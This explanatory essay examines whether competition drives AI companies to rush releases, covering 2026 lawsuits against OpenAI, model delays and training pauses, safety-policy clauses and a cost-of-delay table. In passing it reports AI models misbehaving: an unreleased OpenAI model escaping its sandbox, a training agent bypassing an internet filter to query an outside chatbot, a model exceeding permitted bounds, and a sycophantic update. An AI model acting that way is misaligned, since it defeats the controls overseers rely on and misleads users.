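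In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' case is among them. In August another judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The allegations remained unproven in December 2026.

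### The states' case about profit

Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of what the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) summarises as a "reckless pursuit of profit". Arizona argues that OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow essential safety measures, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

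The states' suits against OpenAI rest on consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states could win by proving that OpenAI misled its customers, without proving that it hurried a launch because of competition. A victory would therefore not establish whether competition was the motive unless the trials brought out evidence about how OpenAI made its decisions.

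### Missing research and unused research

A chatbot can reach the public before anyone has studied its effects, but OpenAI released its flattering update after published work had described the fault and its likely cause. The company's approval process did not include a test for it. More money for university research would probably not have stopped that launch, but a rule requiring a sycophancy test before every update might have.

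With companion chatbots, the problem was mostly that the research did not exist. When Character.AI opened to the public, nobody had run a long trial of how such a product affects lonely teenagers, and nobody could have run one quickly. But in 2020, people inside OpenAI knew from Krueger's tests of a danger that outside researchers had hardly begun to study, and her results helped nobody outside the company. If OpenAI's internal knowledge counts, then, the research existed but went unused.

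Unused research looks more useful in hindsight than it was. Somebody has warned about almost every possible fault in language models, and a company can't delay each launch until it has ruled out all of them. The case for checking for sycophancy before a launch was stronger than most because several teams had measured it in real products, including OpenAI's. The warnings about Replika were less precise. They gave OpenAI good reason to study distressed users, but the company couldn't have used them to predict how many such users there would be or which design would harm them.

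Market incentives may explain both kinds of failure. A company that judges an update by how many users return has little reason to look for research on why returning might be bad for them. Companies also have little reason to pay for a year-long study of loneliness if they earn nothing from it. These incentives can exist without a close rival. Among these cases, the Bing launch has the strongest public evidence that a rival influenced the timing.

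### How common such releases are

Stanford HAI's AI Index lists 362 documented AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The figures cover every kind of AI and include only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Journalists and lawyers look for harm from chatbots much more actively now than they did in 2023. More people also use chatbots, with ChatGPT alone growing from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million by that autumn. Incidents could therefore have risen 55 percent even if the rate of harm per user stayed constant or fell.

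Well-known failures also draw attention away from the releases that went well. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the one it withdrew is the best known. But the lack of a scandal is weak evidence that a release was safe. The March 2025 version, which Altman later counted among the sycophantic ones, had been in use for about a month before its successor's flattery became a public issue.

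## Releases that were delayed or withheld, and what delay costs

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each delayed or restricted at least one model in 2026, so competition does not make restraint impossible. But a company loses little by delaying if it couldn't have served more customers anyway, or if its rivals are waiting too. How strongly these cases count against the market explanation depends on why each company held back and what it gave up.

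### Models held back from customers

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of opening it to all customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which doubts Anthropic's motives, quotes his message.

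Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give a rough idea of what Anthropic lost. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, scored about 161. If Mythos was already that capable in February, it would have beaten the best public model then, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, by about 5 points. It would have led for about two months, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, which is slightly longer than models typically lead. This estimate may be too high, because Anthropic might have kept improving the model until June.

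The public version, Fable, differs from Mythos only in its stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the company was probably worried mainly about misuse. It presumably spent some of the four months building those safeguards, which made a public version possible.

OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days before that report, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after it, so OpenAI had reason to expect that some customers would leave. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product while its rivals are launching theirs. The delay was short, though, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

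Google restricted access to Argon at first, but this did not slow the rest of the Gemini 4 family much. Google has rolled out four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can also limit a launch because it is short of computing power, so a limited launch is weak evidence of caution.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Presumably he meant that companies already wait when they find a problem. That would be reassuring about problems a company finds and has a reason to fix, but less reassuring about problems its customers enjoy.

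### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also stopped training twice in two months, both times after its models had done something it had not authorised. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). Harrison Dupré (2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*) adds that OpenAI was slowing both the development and the release of new models.

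The August pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The pause may have delayed later models, but it delayed Astra only briefly, if at all.

In late September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access and had questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only after adding safeguards. Experts interviewed by a Russian business radio station for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that the company was willing to give its rivals time, and suspected that publicity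 was part of the reason for the pause.

OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It didn't give a figure, and the loss may have been smaller than the phrase suggests. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that two weeks before the pause, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that train models can often run them too. If OpenAI used the idle ones to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away, the pause brought in some revenue as well as causing a delay.

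The incidents also gave OpenAI selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. A firm that cared only about profit might have paused too. The pauses are still evidence against a simple race, in which a firm would have kept training and accepted the risk, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up sales to prevent harm that nobody could trace to it.

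### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

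*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects from the teams that train new models and make them run efficiently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers. Engineers who fix security flaws are not making the next model more capable. But smaller research projects continued during the pretraining delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

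Some of this work protects Anthropic as much as the public, because a company that has spent billions on a model has an interest in stopping a competitor or a foreign government from stealing it. The work on alignment is better evidence that the company will pay for safety, although customers also want a model that does what they ask.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the company's delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a finished model probably costs more in the short run than starting the next one late, because the company has already paid for training and earns nothing from the public until release. Anthropic still had new products to sell, because it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three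 weeks before it announced the pause.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The post also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, which said it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

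Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed the decision to delay as a business risk before the company listed on the stock market on 19 November, so it is unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay afterwards to impress the public. The company could still choose when to publicise the decision, and it did so 11 days after the listing.

The six-week delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic now works. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. At that rate, progress that took a year in 2025 now takes about 26 weeks, or 32 with the delay. If independent safety researchers have not also doubled their speed, Anthropic's lead over them is still growing, only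 slightly more slowly.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research can start immediately. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build their successors without human involvement.

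The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each new model is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a post of 2 December, Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability. Six waits would then add up to 12 weeks. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic could keep using the previous model for research while it waited.

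Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own. The difference is a rough sign of how much competition limits the company, which will accept two weeks while its rivals accept none but says two or three months would be right if everyone had to wait. Other explanations are less flattering, such as that it is easy to ask for a law that may never pass. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, so the company may also lengthen the wait on its own later.

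### What a delay costs

Anthropic's share filing showed that most of its sales come from models less than six months old. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that developers recover the cost of training a model within a few months. If both are right, a company has a short time to earn back a very large sum, and each week of delay shortens it.

The following numbers are invented. A company expects its new model to earn $1 billion a week for 26 weeks, until a rival releases something better. It has already spent $15 billion on training and cannot get this back. It then delays the release by six weeks while the rival keeps to its schedule. During the delay, the company can keep selling its old model to customers who stay. The table covers the same 26 weeks in every case and leaves out the cost of running the models.

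| Case | Sales of the old model during the delay | Sales of the new model | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | $26 billion | **$11 billion** |
| Delay, and all customers leave until the new model comes out | None | $20 billion | **$5 billion** |
| Delay, and the old model earns $0.6 billion a week | $3.6 billion | $20 billion | **$8.6 billion** |
| Every company delays, and the old model earns $0.9 billion a week | $5.4 billion | $20 billion | **$10.4 billion** |

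In the worst case the company loses 23 percent of its sales but 55 percent of its profit, because the cost of training stays the same. The loss depends on how much more the new model would have earned than the old one:

lost profit = 6 weeks × (new model's weekly sales − old model's weekly sales)

If the old model still earns $0.6 billion a week, the company loses $2.4 billion. If every company waits, customers have nothing better to switch to, and the loss falls to $0.6 billion. The new model would also sell for longer, since the rival's replacement would arrive later. A company can therefore sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

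Real sales are not steady. A delay costs more than the table shows if the first weeks after a launch are the most profitable because the model is then the best available. It costs less if the company can make up the time. Anthropic delayed the start of training, not the release of a finished model, so any lost sales will come only when the next model would have gone on sale.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer. The nearest commercial competitor is therefore the more likely reason that six weeks feels long.

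Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces some funds to buy them, Tech Trenches notes. The rise therefore doesn't show how investors judged the delay, though it makes it hard to argue that they punished it.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when it decided on the delay, and the sale later raised $81 billion. Economic models suggest that firms in urgent need of cash have more reason to race. A smaller developer with the same bills and no prospect of such funding might not have been able to afford a six-week delay.

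### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies show more directly that competition limits what each will promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It had pledged to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

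Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions help, but a less careful developer's release can still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

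The two clauses are unusually good evidence because the companies wrote them before facing a particular decision, and because neither clause makes the company that wrote it look good. They don't prove that either company has ever used its clause. Anthropic also did better than its policy required in November, when it delayed pretraining without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Tech Trenches sees little improvement in this, because Anthropic still decides for itself when the security and alignment work is good enough.

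A company can slow its training while competing as hard as ever for customers. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within days of launching two new ones. Those launches came an hour after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The new models brought in money at once, while the pause affected models that customers had never seen.

At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, according to Siddiqui. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that a few days later Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping.

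OpenAI took this further on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company itself, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

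It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published its own results even though they show competitors how far it has got. Doing so gives up a modest commercial advantage for the sake of a common standard, and it lets other companies check part of what OpenAI says about its pace.

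Perplexity would be a poor speed limit by itself. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, says that perplexity measures only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies because they divide text into pieces differently. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The graph also includes an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2, so OpenAI had a successor despite the September pause.

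Executives also give reasons other than competition between companies for refusing to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He adds that the technology has great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely. OpenAI describes AI development in national and human terms as well as commercial ones. These reasons are convenient for companies that sell AI, but they would still apply if Anthropic and OpenAI had no commercial interests.

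### Who wants a slowdown

Amodei (2026) warned in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI worse. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His warning deserves some weight because an executive who says this about his own industry invites regulators to step in. But it also suits a company that sells itself as the careful one, and the company gives up nothing unless it acts on the warning.

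He also believes markets can spread good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In his account, competition for talent counteracts competition for sales. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

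thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. The post also disputes how consistently Anthropic lives up to its principles. The company sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the near term, it argues, and sometimes doesn't. The long delay of Mythos supports Amodei, while the decision to drop the pause pledge in the same month that the delay began does not.

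Warnings from employees are harder to dismiss as marketing. Some employees called for slower development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his shares in the company. Someone who gives up money to issue a warning probably believes it, but his sincerity is little evidence that he is right or that commercial pressure made development dangerous. Employees who left because they thought the danger was exaggerated would also have attracted less attention.

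### Who objects

Some people reject the slowdown because they distrust those who would run it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also argued that regulating laboratories that can afford many lawyers would let the established companies write the rules and keep others out.

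Economic theory allows for this, since a costly rule can raise the profits of firms that can comply. Amodei's proposals would bind frontier developers more than start-ups like Argil, so the charge is weaker for now, though it would be stronger if Argil wanted to train its own frontier model. The charge also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its own model, which slowed the company and imposed nothing on anyone else.

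A Tech Trenches post suggests a different kind of self-interest. It says that developers have been calling their products dangerous and asking for regulation since 2019, and that a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. This motive may well explain some of the publicity, but it explains less about why Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, because the company mostly defended that decision long afterwards.

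Others, such as Häggström, think the companies are not slowing down nearly enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, but he took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, and after the second he thought 85 was closer.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which the companies were still setting up in December. No court can enforce it. According to thezvi, Altman has said the companies also agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices.

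Government pressure is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's November delay. The Associated Press reported that on the day Trump signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop a model. In his essay, Amodei went well beyond the accord by calling for mandatory tests and for powers to block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. A company that only wanted to satisfy the White House would not have needed to propose these measures.

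The accord could still make future delays cheaper if the signatories use it to agree on when they should all wait. A careful company would then lose roughly $0.6 billion, as in the example above, instead of $2.4 billion. But each company would need to believe that the others were keeping to the agreement, and Chinese developers have not signed it.
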